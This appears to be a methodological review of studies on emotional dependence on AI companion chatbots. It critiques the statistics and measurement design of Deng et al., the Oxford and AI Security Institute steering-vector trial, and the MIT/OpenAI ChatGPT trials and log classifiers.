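The statistics reported for the rebound in the mild distress group are inconsistent. Both the main text and the appendix give *Z* = 1.05 and *p* = .040, but a *Z* of 1.05 corresponds to a *p* of about .29, which is far from significant.

One of the two numbers must be wrong, and it is almost certainly the *p*. If the *Z* were a typing error for 2.05, *p* would be .040 and the rebound would be significant, but the τ in the appendix fits the printed *Z*. For a fixed number of scores, *Z* is roughly proportional to τ. In the same group, a τ of −0.432 goes with a *Z* of −2.66, and −0.342 with −2.10, so *Z* is a little over six times τ. The τ for the rebound is 0.174, which implies a *Z* of about 1.05. The other 11 *p*-values for depression match their *Z* values, apart from rounding.

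This doesn't prove that there was no rebound. The printed figures fit a test that treated the 20 scores, two from each of the ten people, as separate measurements, ignoring which scores belonged to the same person. If everyone's depression score had risen by one point, comparing each person's two scores would easily detect the change. The pooled test would probably miss it, because scores differ between people by much more than one point. Deng and colleagues say that several people approached or passed the cutoff of 10 by day 14. This matters for those people whatever the *p*-value, but a group that started with moderate depression would probably have some members near 10 anyway.

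The questionnaire is also badly suited to detecting a rebound within a week. If the study used the standard wording, the day 7 score covers the week before the study and the week of chatting, and the day 14 score covers the week of chatting and the week after. Because both scores include the week of chatting, a rise from day 7 to day 14 would strictly mean that the week after the chatting was worse than the week before it. People's memories aren't that precise, and recent days probably count for more, but a daily mood question would have avoided the problem.

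### The week without prompts

Signs of dependence would have been easiest to see in the second week, because 102 people had just lost access to the website. But Deng and colleagues sampled mood only during use, so they have no record of whether anyone missed their character that week.

In the posts collected for *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers who had tried to quit Character.AI described feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without their chatbots. One asked whether it was healthy to cry because a favourite bot was down. People who post about quitting have probably found it harder than most, so these accounts don't show how common such feelings are, but they do suggest what to ask study participants. The questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* already has items about becoming restless or irritable if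 prohibited from using the companion. Its respondents had to imagine this, whereas Deng and colleagues could have asked their participants how they actually felt.

Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, did this with social media, asking 51 students to stay off social networks for a week and sending them prompts about mood and craving at three random times a day. The prompts started three days before the break and continued for four days after it. Craving did not increase. Negative feelings and boredom decreased somewhat, but so did positive feelings, whether or not the students had signs of problematic use. A question about overall well-being might have shown no change, because the two effects point in opposite directions. Companion users would therefore not necessarily have suffered in the second week, and some might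 have felt better.

It's also unclear how much of a break the second week was. The participants already used companion apps, and unless they gave those up too, they could have gone back to them on day 8. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a more controlled break in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or 14 days, and used a browser extension to block 36 services and check for messages sent from other devices. Participants also completed 11 daily surveys about their mood, work and contact with other people.

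People in the 14-day group became slightly less lonely than those in the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also had more social interactions, and this difference grew over the two weeks, which a survey on the last day could not have shown. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the daily surveys didn't ask about craving, so the results can't show how companion users would react. But the same design would work for companion users if researchers added one or two questions about missing the AI.

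Deng and colleagues did not measure dependence, so their conclusions about it are speculative. They sorted the characters into four roles and found that mood rose or stayed the same in every combination of role and user group except one: it fell by 0.12 points when people in the comorbid risk group chatted with romantic companions. They suggest that romantic characters may "amplify emotional dependency" in vulnerable users, based on this fall and the weaker benefits of these characters in other groups. The fall was small and not significant at the usual level (*p* was between .05 and .10). It could also reflect who chose these characters, since people in the earlier interviews said they picked characters to match how they were feeling.

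### No missing answers

Deng and colleagues report 2,142 mood surveys from seven days. That is the maximum for 102 participants with 21 surveys each, so nobody missed a survey.

This is very unlikely to happen by chance, even with enthusiastic participants. If everyone had a 99.9% chance of completing each survey, there would be only a 12% chance that they would complete them all. At 99%, the chance is practically zero. Participants in experience sampling studies usually miss a fair number of prompts, and in other studies of this kind some people dropped out. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day diary study of an AI companion, recruited 24 people, five of whom withdrew. Wadsley and Ihssen had to exclude 16 of their 51 students from the mood analysis for answering too few prompts, and a fifth of Zhao and colleagues' participants didn't complete the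 final survey.

Deng and colleagues made missing answers less likely by building the surveys into the session. Anyone who logged in and chatted for ten minutes would probably pick three emojis as well. But this doesn't explain why no one missed any of the 714 daily sessions. Payment may have depended on finishing every session, or the analysis may have included only the 102 people who finished. The researchers could also have let people make up for missed days.

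Each explanation would affect the results differently. If people had to finish to be paid, those who found the chats upsetting had a reason to continue, and people who wanted to chat for three hours are hard to distinguish from those who were only there for the money. If the analysis left out people who stopped, the mood trends describe only those who stayed. Some of the missing people may have quit because they were bored, but others may have quit because they noticed that they were getting too attached, and a study of onset especially needs to include them. The number of people who started the week, and the reasons that those who left gave for leaving, would help to settle this.

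### What the chat log could and couldn't show

The chat log is of little use for detecting dependence because the researchers told participants how much to chat. Participants exchanged about 24 message pairs a day on average, and the averages for the four groups ranged only from 23 to 29. People who came to need the companion more would normally chat longer or more often, but the fixed daily task left them little room to do so.

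The content of the messages varied more. Deng and colleagues ran all the conversations through an OpenAI moderation tool that flags harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and two of them checked the flagged messages. The tool flagged 24% of the message pairs in the healthy group, compared with 6% in the anxiety-dominant group, 11% in the mild distress group and 9% in the comorbid risk group, so counting flagged messages would not have been a good way to find troubled users. Much of the flagged content was violent fiction. One user described a sword fight in gory detail to an anime villain and was in a better mood afterwards.

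Deng and colleagues argue that the timing of flagged messages is more revealing than their number. In the healthy group, flagged messages took up a similar stretch of the conversation every day, but in the distressed groups it varied a lot from day to day. However, smaller groups produce less stable averages, and the anxiety-dominant group had about 21 flagged pairs a day from 12 people, compared with about 318 from 57 people in the healthy group. One person skipping the fight scenes for a day could change the smaller group's figure considerably, so the irregularity may have nothing to do with anxiety.

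### What one final survey would have missed

Despite these problems, the design produced information that a single questionnaire on day 14 could not have. Such a questionnaire would have shown that people in the comorbid risk group had depressive symptoms, but not that these symptoms had declined over the two weeks. It would also have missed the anxiety-dominant group's low point in mood on day 5. Mood was already recovering by day 7, so if the dip was real, even a survey at the end of a one-week study would have missed its lowest point.

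The daily ratings also make it possible to distinguish mood changes during a chat from changes over a week. In the anxiety-dominant group, mood rose slightly within sessions on average, while daily averages fell from day 1 to day 5. Neither trend is well established, but the combination is worth looking for because people who depend on a companion for relief might feel better after every chat and worse between chats. A survey given only right after chats would not capture mood between them.

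The analysis could have made more use of the three daily ratings here. Suppose a user's mood is 4 at login and 4.5 after chatting on day 1, and 3 at login and 4.5 after chatting on day 7 (invented figures). The ratings after chatting are the same on both days, and the daily average falls but doesn't show why. Only a comparison of the login ratings with the later ones shows that the user now arrives in a worse mood and gets three times as much relief from the chat. Deng and colleagues already have the data to check how many of their 102 participants followed this pattern.

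## A month-long UK trial that tracked liking and attachment separately

Deng and colleagues had no comparison group and never asked participants whether they missed their characters. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, addressed both gaps in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In spring 2025, they had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to friendlier or more distant versions and asked them every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

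### Liking and wanting

The trial tests an idea from addiction research. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like, but wanting can persist or grow as liking fades. A gambler may enjoy each evening at the slot machines less than the last and still find it harder to stay home. Kirk and colleagues suspected that when an AI behaves like a friend, people's enjoyment of the conversations could similarly fade while their desire for them stayed the same or grew.

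This would matter for detecting when dependence begins. A satisfaction survey would suggest that such a user was losing interest, and a usage log might show no change in how much they chat. Researchers have to measure liking and attachment repeatedly in the same person to see them diverge.

### How the trial worked

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model that outsiders can modify. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the model's internal activity and more formal and distant when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength, and the trial used five settings from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (warmest). Relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

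The trial steered its models instead of using a simpler written instruction to be friendly, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The scores of models steered at λ = +1.5 or −1.5 changed by less than a quarter of a point. The trial used milder settings, so participants may have had slightly more influence than this test suggests. The unmodified model was as easily swayed as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons are between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold versions (λ below 0).

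Chance also decided what people talked about, either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and participants gave several kinds of ratings, nearly all on scales from 0 to 100:

- After every session, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. The first two ratings together measured liking.
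- Every Friday, they rated seven statements about attachment. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, based on one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".
- Before and after the month, they filled in questionnaires on mental health and social life, and rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one session and 1,820 completed the final survey. Dropout did not differ noticeably between versions of the chatbot.

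The researchers also recruited a separate group of 1,506 people for a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Their responses show how people's answers change over a month without daily conversations. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Although both groups came from the same recruitment website, people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from people willing to do it once.

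### Appeal fell and distress rose

The table compares the warm and cold versions. Differences are in points on the 0–100 scales.

| Rating | How often | Warm minus cold | Trend over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | every session | +5.4 | warm fell 0.17 per session, cold rose 0.19 |
| Helpful | every session | +0.2 (not significant) | stable |
| Separation distress | weekly | +6.0 | rose 1.9 per week, faster for warm |
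| Feeling understood and connected | weekly | +10.3 | fell 1.7 per week, faster for warm |
| Likely to seek AI companionship | before and after | +5.8 at the end | measured only twice |

After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from participants finding the cold versions more engaging as the month went on. Ratings of the warm versions trended down by about 3 points out of 100 over the month. The researchers could measure this decline precisely because they had more than 37,000 ratings, but it is small compared with the loss of pleasure that the gambling example suggests.

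General boredom with the study probably doesn't explain the pattern, because it would have lowered ratings of the cold versions too, and helpfulness would have fallen along with engagement. It's more plausible that the novelty wore off, since jokes and declarations of interest are more striking the first time.

Separation distress rose in all conditions, including among people talking to the cold versions, but Kirk and colleagues report that the last week drove the rise. In the first three weeks, the Friday question was about a break until Monday. In the fourth, participants were about to lose access altogether, so the same question was about a bigger loss.

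A straight-line trend can't distinguish this from gradual growth. Suppose average distress were 40 in weeks 1, 2 and 3 and then jumped to 46.4 in week 4 (invented figures). The fitted slope would be 1.92 points per week, the same as the published figure, even though distress hadn't changed for the first three weeks. The final jump is still informative, because distress at losing access is part of what dependence means. But the attachment it revealed may have existed since the first week. Some participants may also have been sad to lose a pleasant routine or a paid task.

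Everybody lost the routine and the pay, so randomisation helps separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of those losses. Distress rose faster with warmer versions, by an extra 0.61 points per week for each unit of λ. From the first Friday to the last, this added up to a gap of about 3.7 points between the coldest and warmest settings. The chatbot's behaviour therefore contributed modestly to the rise.

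Most measures of attachment and appeal peaked at a warmth setting of around λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because participants found it excessive. The researchers tested 100 models and found that the median commercial model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.27, which is closer to that peak than to either extreme.

People who discussed personal matters also scored higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, by 7.2 points in week 1 and 10.1 points in week 4. The reliance score combined two statements, one about acting on the AI's advice or information and one about wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. The gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew faster, from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Someone who spends twenty sessions discussing policy issues such as the NHS has fewer chances to start relying on the AI or become comfortable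 sharing personal thoughts with it, so part of the difference may simply reflect the assigned topic.

### Saying goodbye

Participants can give ratings carelessly or out of politeness, so the researchers also tested behaviour. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Of those who reached this point, 44% said goodbye.

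Many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines, so this figure means little without a comparison. In the single-session study, 28% chose to say goodbye at the end. Selective dropout can't explain the gap, because the month-long study's rate would still have been 40% even if all 176 people who left early would have skipped the goodbye. Differences in who volunteered for each study might explain some of the gap.

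The test is less convincing as a measure of attachment to the warm versions. Goodbye rates for the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, because the rate was high at moderate warmth and rose again at the coldest setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a cold system would handle a farewell. Its answers apparently disappointed some of them, as 15.8% of those who said goodbye at the coldest setting felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings.

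People who said goodbye had an average separation distress of 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't. This large difference suggests the sadness ratings were more than politeness. But participants had answered the sadness question earlier in the same sitting, which may have influenced whether they said goodbye. The bigger drawback for early warning is that researchers can run this test only once per person, when access is ending anyway.

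### No measurable effect on health

Despite these signs of attachment, the warm versions had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The researchers combined the questionnaires into an emotional score, which mainly covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, and a social score, which mainly covered loneliness and social contact. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones changed the emotional score by −0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and the social score by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals make an average effect as large as a sixth of a standard deviation unlikely, but a small number of people could have been harmed without changing the average much.

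People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. But personal conversations do not seem to have made people worse off, because those who had them ended with about the same emotional health as the single-session group. The policy group ended with better emotional health than the single-session group. It is unclear why a month of discussing policy would help, and the improvement may not be real, since the two studies recruited separately.

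In ratings taken immediately before and after conversations, the warm versions left people feeling about 3 points more positive on a 100-point scale than the cold ones, although this lift shrank over the month. A researcher who measured mood only around sessions would have concluded that the warm chatbot was good for people, and one who used only the health questionnaires would have found no effect, so both would have missed the growing distress.

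### The dependency profile

The summary of *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk about the AI Security Institute's research, describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The averages above don't show that this happened to any individual, because the people who liked the AI less may not have been the same people who grew sadder about losing it.

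Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, then sorted people into four profiles. For 23.4% of participants, separation distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. The last column of the table shows the share expected in each profile if the two trends were independent.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Published share | Share if unrelated |
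|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | falling | rising | 23.4% | 29.0% |
| Engagement | rising | rising | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Disengagement | falling | falling | 19.1% | 13.5% |
| Satiation | rising | falling | 12.7% | 18.3% |

In the first row, liking fell and wanting rose in 23.4% of participants. Overall, liking fell in 23.4 + 19.1 = 42.5% and wanting rose in 23.4 + 44.8 = 68.2%. If the two were independent, 42.5% of 68.2%, or 29.0%, would show both, which is more than the published 23.4%. Wanting rose in 78% of the people whose liking rose, but in only 55% of those whose liking fell, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do. The 23.4% can't serve as an estimate of how many people were becoming dependent, because a sample in which nobody was becoming dependent could easily produce a share this large.

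The differences between randomised groups are better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 20 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency profile. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.32, this implies that roughly 26% of the warm group and 21% of the cold group showed it. The estimate was one more in 28 for personal topics compared with policy, and one more in 12 for a warm chatbot and personal topics compared with a cold chatbot and policy, or about 26% against 18%.

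The size of these effects is uncertain. The profiles were an exploratory analysis, and the tests were one-sided, so they tested for a difference only in the predicted direction. The *p*-values were .012 for warmth, .037 for topic and .004 for the combination. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double them, and the effect of topic would no longer be significant. The estimate for warmth is also imprecise. Its *p*-value implies a plausible range of about 1 to 9 percentage points for the true difference.

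It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from wanting. Suppose that liking fell in 47% of people with a warm chatbot and 38% of people with a cold one, and that distress rose in 55% of those people in both groups (the first two figures are invented). The dependency shares would then be 26% and 21%, just as in the trial, even though warmth had no effect on wanting. This is plausible because the warm versions started out more engaging, so liking for them had further to fall. Wanting probably played some part, because distress was separately found to rise faster with warmer versions, but the profiles alone don't show how much. The shares of people whose wanting rose and fell in each randomised group would settle this.

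Another difficulty is that, according to the Methods, the rule for assigning profiles uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose distress rose by a tenth of a point a week counts the same as someone whose distress rose by ten points. The statistical model used to estimate the trends also pulls each person's estimate towards the average of the whole sample. This is usually sensible because it stops a few odd answers from producing an extreme trend, but average distress was rising by 1.9 points a week, so the model pulls falling trends upwards. If a participant's own answers fell by 1 point a week and the model gave them the same weight as the average, the estimate would be a rise of about half a point, and the participant would count as wanting the AI more. The model treats all the randomised groups alike, so this affects the total share more than the comparison between groups.

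Kirk and colleagues also compared the gap between trends (the wanting slope minus the liking slope), which avoids relying on direction alone. The gaps were clearly larger in the companionship conditions, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. But again, a larger gap can come from falling liking, and people can have a large gap while enjoying the AI more than before.

The profile could also miss the people who most need help, because emotional dependence, as defined, doesn't require enjoyment to fall. A user who looks forward to every chat, enjoys it and can't bear to go a day without it would be classed under "engagement", the largest and supposedly healthy group. Falling enjoyment may be a later stage of dependence, or a separate route into it.

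### One question, asked four times

The measure of wanting is the weakest part of the trial, because sadness that something is over isn't quite the same as a drive to get more of it. People can be sad at the end of a holiday without wanting to book another. The weekly statement about wishing to talk to the AI between sessions seems closer to wanting, and the researchers could repeat the profile analysis with it.

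Four answers per person are also too few to establish an individual trend. Suppose each weekly rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but modest figure for a 100-point scale. A slope based on four ratings then has a standard error of about 4.5 points per week, more than twice the average rise. A person whose distress was truly rising at the average rate would appear to be getting less distressed about a third of the time. The model corrects many of these mistakes by pulling individual estimates towards the average, but this relies on other people's answers, so it is little help in deciding whether a particular user is in trouble. Individual trends in liking are more reliable because they draw on up to 20 sessions per person, with two ratings in each.

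A daily question about wanting would have taken a few seconds and produced five times as many answers. Participants also went three times from Friday to Monday without a session, and the researchers could have asked them on Sunday afternoon whether they felt an urge to talk to the AI. Rising urges over successive weekends would be much better evidence of onset than sadness on the day the study ended.

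Assigned use also limits the trial. Participants had one short session per weekday, so those who wanted more couldn't have it, and nobody had a reason to try to cut down. The trial therefore couldn't observe difficulty cutting back, which is part of dependence. Sessions followed the researchers' schedule, whereas someone becoming dependent would turn to the AI at a moment of need, perhaps late at night. The surveys stopped when access did, so they can't show whether the sadness lasted beyond the weekend.

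Some participants may have been dependent on AI before the trial began. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Heavy AI users reported separation distress 11.4 points higher than people who rarely or never used AI. This is a difference in level, like user A's high but stable score in the earlier example, and doesn't mean their attachment grew faster during the month. People with worse social health found the AI less engaging but were more likely to want AI companionship in future.

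### Would a survey at the end have been enough?

A single survey on the last day would have been enough for many of the main results. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, so that survey could have shown that people with warm chatbots were sadder to lose them and more interested in future companionship. Even the estimated trend in distress gained little precision from the middle weeks. If errors are independent and equally large, a slope based on all four Fridays has a standard error only about 5% smaller than one based on the first and last.

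The extra measurements showed how the effects changed over time. A one-session experiment would have shown the warm versions to be 11 points more engaging, and a final survey would have shown 4 points, but neither alone would have revealed that the advantage was shrinking. A final survey would also have shown that people with warm chatbots felt more understood, but not that this feeling had been declining for weeks. The Friday surveys showed that most of the rise in distress came at the end, which is the main reason to doubt that dependence built up gradually.

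People might be able to report some of these changes afterwards. The trial's data could test this directly, because participants rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship before and after the month, and at the end they also judged how much it had changed. If the people whose ratings rose most also said they had become more likely to seek it, a retrospective question would be a simpler substitute for at least this measurement. If many of them reported no change, that would be good evidence that repeated questions can detect a shift that people don't notice in themselves.

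## The MIT and OpenAI trial: usage logs compared with reported dependence

Participants in the British trial had one short session each weekday, so researchers couldn't tell from usage records who wanted more. In an earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. The researchers logged every conversation and asked about emotional dependence every week, so they could compare participants' usage with the dependence they reported.

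### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots and one of three kinds of topic, which makes nine conditions:

- **Chatbot:** ordinary text, a voice with a neutral and professional manner, or a voice with a more expressive and emotionally engaging manner.
- **Topic:** anything the participant liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set non-personal topic (such as how historical events shaped technology).

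Participants answered questionnaires daily, weekly and at the end. The four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

Participants in the trial exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. In a companion paper about the logs, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) count 31,857 conversations, or about 1.2 per person per day. The average participant chatted for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and daily use changed little over the four weeks. Most people apparently did the task and stopped. A few chatted for much longer, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day.

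### Two versions of the results

Fang and colleagues have published two versions of their results, which differ on the main comparison. In March 2025, they reported that people assigned voice chatbots ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text chatbots, after adjustment for how long they chatted. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. The October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although the conversations differed between them.

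The revised result is more believable, partly because adjusting for chatting time can bias the comparison. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but the chatbot can then change how long people chat. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging voice group but keener than most of the text group. If keen people become more dependent whichever chatbot they have, comparing people with equal chatting times will make the voice look protective even if it has no effect on dependence.

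The March *p*-values also look too small for a trial of this size. Take the finding that people with the neutral voice were 0.04 points less lonely than people with text (*p* = .005). Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, and the starting score predicted the final one with a coefficient of 0.88. If final scores were about as spread out as starting scores, the part that starting scores don't explain has a standard deviation of

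0.77 × √(1 − 0.88²) ≈ 0.37

With about 327 people per chatbot, the standard error of a difference between two chatbots is then

0.37 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.029

A difference of 0.04 would be 1.4 standard errors, which gives a *p* of about .16. The published *p* implies a standard error half as large. An analysis that treated each person's four weekly records as if they came from four different people would produce a standard error of about that size, though there could be another explanation.

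A null result could hide an effect on a few users, who matter more than the average for early warning. The same calculation for emotional dependence suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 points between two chatbots, on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose that one chatbot made one in 20 users dependent, raising their scores by two points, and didn't affect anyone else. The average would rise by 0.1 points, and the trial would have missed this about one time in five.

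### People who chose to chat more

The main positive finding in the revised version is that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the March version, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less contact with people, more problematic use and more dependence. The association with dependence had the largest coefficient (0.10), though all four were small.

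The trial measured use with logs and dependence with questionnaires, so the link between them can't be due to the kind of biased recall found in dependent smokers.

But participants chose how many extra minutes to spend chatting, so long chats may have made people dependent, people who were becoming dependent may have stayed longer, or something else may have caused both. The revised version reports that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, scored higher on dependence and problematic use, and such people might also enjoy longer conversations. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study, found some evidence that more chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation and that feeling less connected predicted later increases in use.

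Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's first dependence score, which partly accounts for the fact that people who start out dependent also finish dependent. The adjustment is imperfect because one short questionnaire measures dependence imperfectly. A person's average use over the month also includes the final days, when any dependence may already have formed, so the average can't show whether the use or the dependence came first.

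Researchers could use the trial's data to check whether a week of unusually heavy use, compared with that person's own average, tends to come before or after a rise in their dependence score. A log could give the earlier warning if use rises first, but regular questions would be better if dependence does. Because use was logged daily and dependence was scored only weekly, a rise in use could appear to come several days earlier just because the next questionnaire wasn't due yet.

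### Starting late and starting low

Two features of the dependence measure would have made onset hard to detect in any analysis. The first is that participants didn't answer the dependence items until they had used the chatbot for a week. If someone became attached within the first few days, their score would already be high at the first measurement and could stay flat for the rest of the month, like user A's in the invented example. Adjusting for the first score would then remove the change that the researchers wanted to find.

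A practical reason to wait until after day 0 to measure dependence is that people can't sensibly rate how much they would miss a chatbot they have never used. But 47% of the participants already used ChatGPT in text at least a few times a week and could have answered on day 0. Without those answers, it's impossible to separate any dependence they had before the trial from changes during its first week.

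*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) avoided this problem. For five weeks, one group used an assigned AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while another used AI as usual. Everyone rated the statement "I feel attached to" the assigned AI at the start of the study and every week after. The researchers could therefore compare later ratings with the first ones, and use the second group to see how much ratings changed without the extra emotional use. However, the statement measures attachment rather than dependence, and it is much weaker than the items Fang and colleagues used.

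The second problem is that scores were close to the bottom of the scale. The average at the first measurement was 1.45 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.73. These two numbers limit how many people could have been in the upper part of the scale. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the share of people scoring at least 3 can't exceed

0.73² / (0.73² + 1.55²) ≈ 18%

where 1.55 is the distance from the average to 3. The real share was probably well below this limit. Even the limit means that more than four in five participants disagreed with the items on the whole, so the trial had few people in whom to study strong dependence.

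A study of onset needs people who aren't dependent yet, so low scores at the start are fine in themselves. But with items as strongly worded as "unbearable emptiness", a person could go from not caring about the chatbot to looking forward to it all day and still choose 1 both times.

### A shift in whom people would turn to

A milder question from the same trial did pick up a change. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports the results by topic:

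| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | fell 10.3% | rose 11.6% |
| Open-ended | fell 5.4% | rose 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Participants preferred humans at the start. The non-personal group is the useful comparison, since its members also talked to ChatGPT every day and answered the same questions. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the difference suggests that the personal conversations changed people's preferences. The article reports standard errors but no significance tests, so it's hard to say how certain the differences between groups are, especially between personal and open-ended topics.

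This doesn't contradict the finding that assigned conditions had no significant effect on dependence. A person can discover that ChatGPT is good for discussing a family argument, and prefer it for that, without being upset when it is down. The preference is also self-reported, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* acknowledges that it may not match what people do when they next have a bad day.

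Still, a change in preference is a plausible early sign, and asking about it only twice made it less informative. If good experiences of support drive the change, as the article argues, a person's preference should jump after a particularly helpful conversation and stay higher. If people just get used to the chatbot, the preference should rise a little each week. Both patterns would produce the same answers at the start and end of the month. A short question every evening, matched with that day's conversation in the log, could distinguish them.

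### Detecting emotion in the logs

Phang and colleagues went beyond counting minutes. They built 25 automated classifiers, which use a language model to check conversations for emotional cues, and ran them on over three million ChatGPT conversations without any human reading the text. The process had four steps:

1. A language filter removed conversations that weren't in English.
2. Five broad classifiers checked each whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence.
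3. If a relevant broad classifier fired, narrower ones looked for specific cues. Twelve covered the user's messages (for example, seeking support), six covered the AI's (for example, calling the user "honey"), and two covered exchanges between them.
4. For each user, the researchers calculated the share of conversations in which each classifier had fired.

Running the narrow checks only on conversations that the broad classifiers mark as emotional saves a lot of computing, but it misses any conversation the broad classifiers miss. In the trial data, a single positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation, which inflates the figures for long chats. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of messages, it will wrongly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones. Heavy users would then look more emotional partly because they write more. Phang and colleagues adjust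 for this in an appendix, and for ordinary ChatGPT use they had the model classify each conversation as a whole.

The researchers tested the classifiers on a small set of internal examples and found that the classifiers' results correlated with users' survey answers. This is encouraging, but it only means that people who had more emotional conversations tended to describe their use differently. It doesn't show that the classifiers can detect changes in one person's use. Phang and colleagues regard the results as a description of general patterns and expect the classifiers to make some mistakes on individual conversations.

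More basically, the dependence classifier can miss distress at being without the AI. It checks the text for hints that the user depends on the AI for emotional validation or support. But this distress happens when the user isn't writing to the AI, so it appears in the text only if the user mentions it later.

### Heavy users and emotional users

To study ordinary use, Phang and colleagues compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which allows spoken conversation in real time. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages sent on any day counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users.

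In November 2024, 4,076 people across both groups answered a pop-up survey about their relationship with ChatGPT. Power users were slightly more likely to call it a friend, to find it more comfortable than face-to-face contact and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. But only a minority in each group saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. The classifiers also activated more often for power users.

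The survey may have missed some of the most relevant users. Answering was voluntary, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Someone who talked to ChatGPT on a phone every night but never opened the website could not have responded.

Even among the power users, most conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as saying that emotional interactions made up a large part of usage for only a small group of these heavy users. A warning system based on volume alone would therefore mostly flag people whose use isn't primarily emotional. Adding the classifiers would narrow the search considerably, though a person can have many emotional conversations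 without being dependent.

The power-user sample is also unsuitable for studying onset. The researchers began collecting a person's daily messages only after that person had entered the top 1,000, so they missed the weeks in which use was growing. Because they chose people on an unusually heavy day, many would use ChatGPT less afterwards, whatever was happening in their lives. To observe escalation, researchers would have to follow a random sample of new users from their first day and see who became a heavy user.

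### How many people a platform would have to find

Estimates of emotional use vary widely depending on whether they count people or interactions. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involved it. These figures are compatible because someone who seeks comfort in three out of 100 interactions is counted in the survey's 25%, but only three of their interactions count as emotional in the company's figure.

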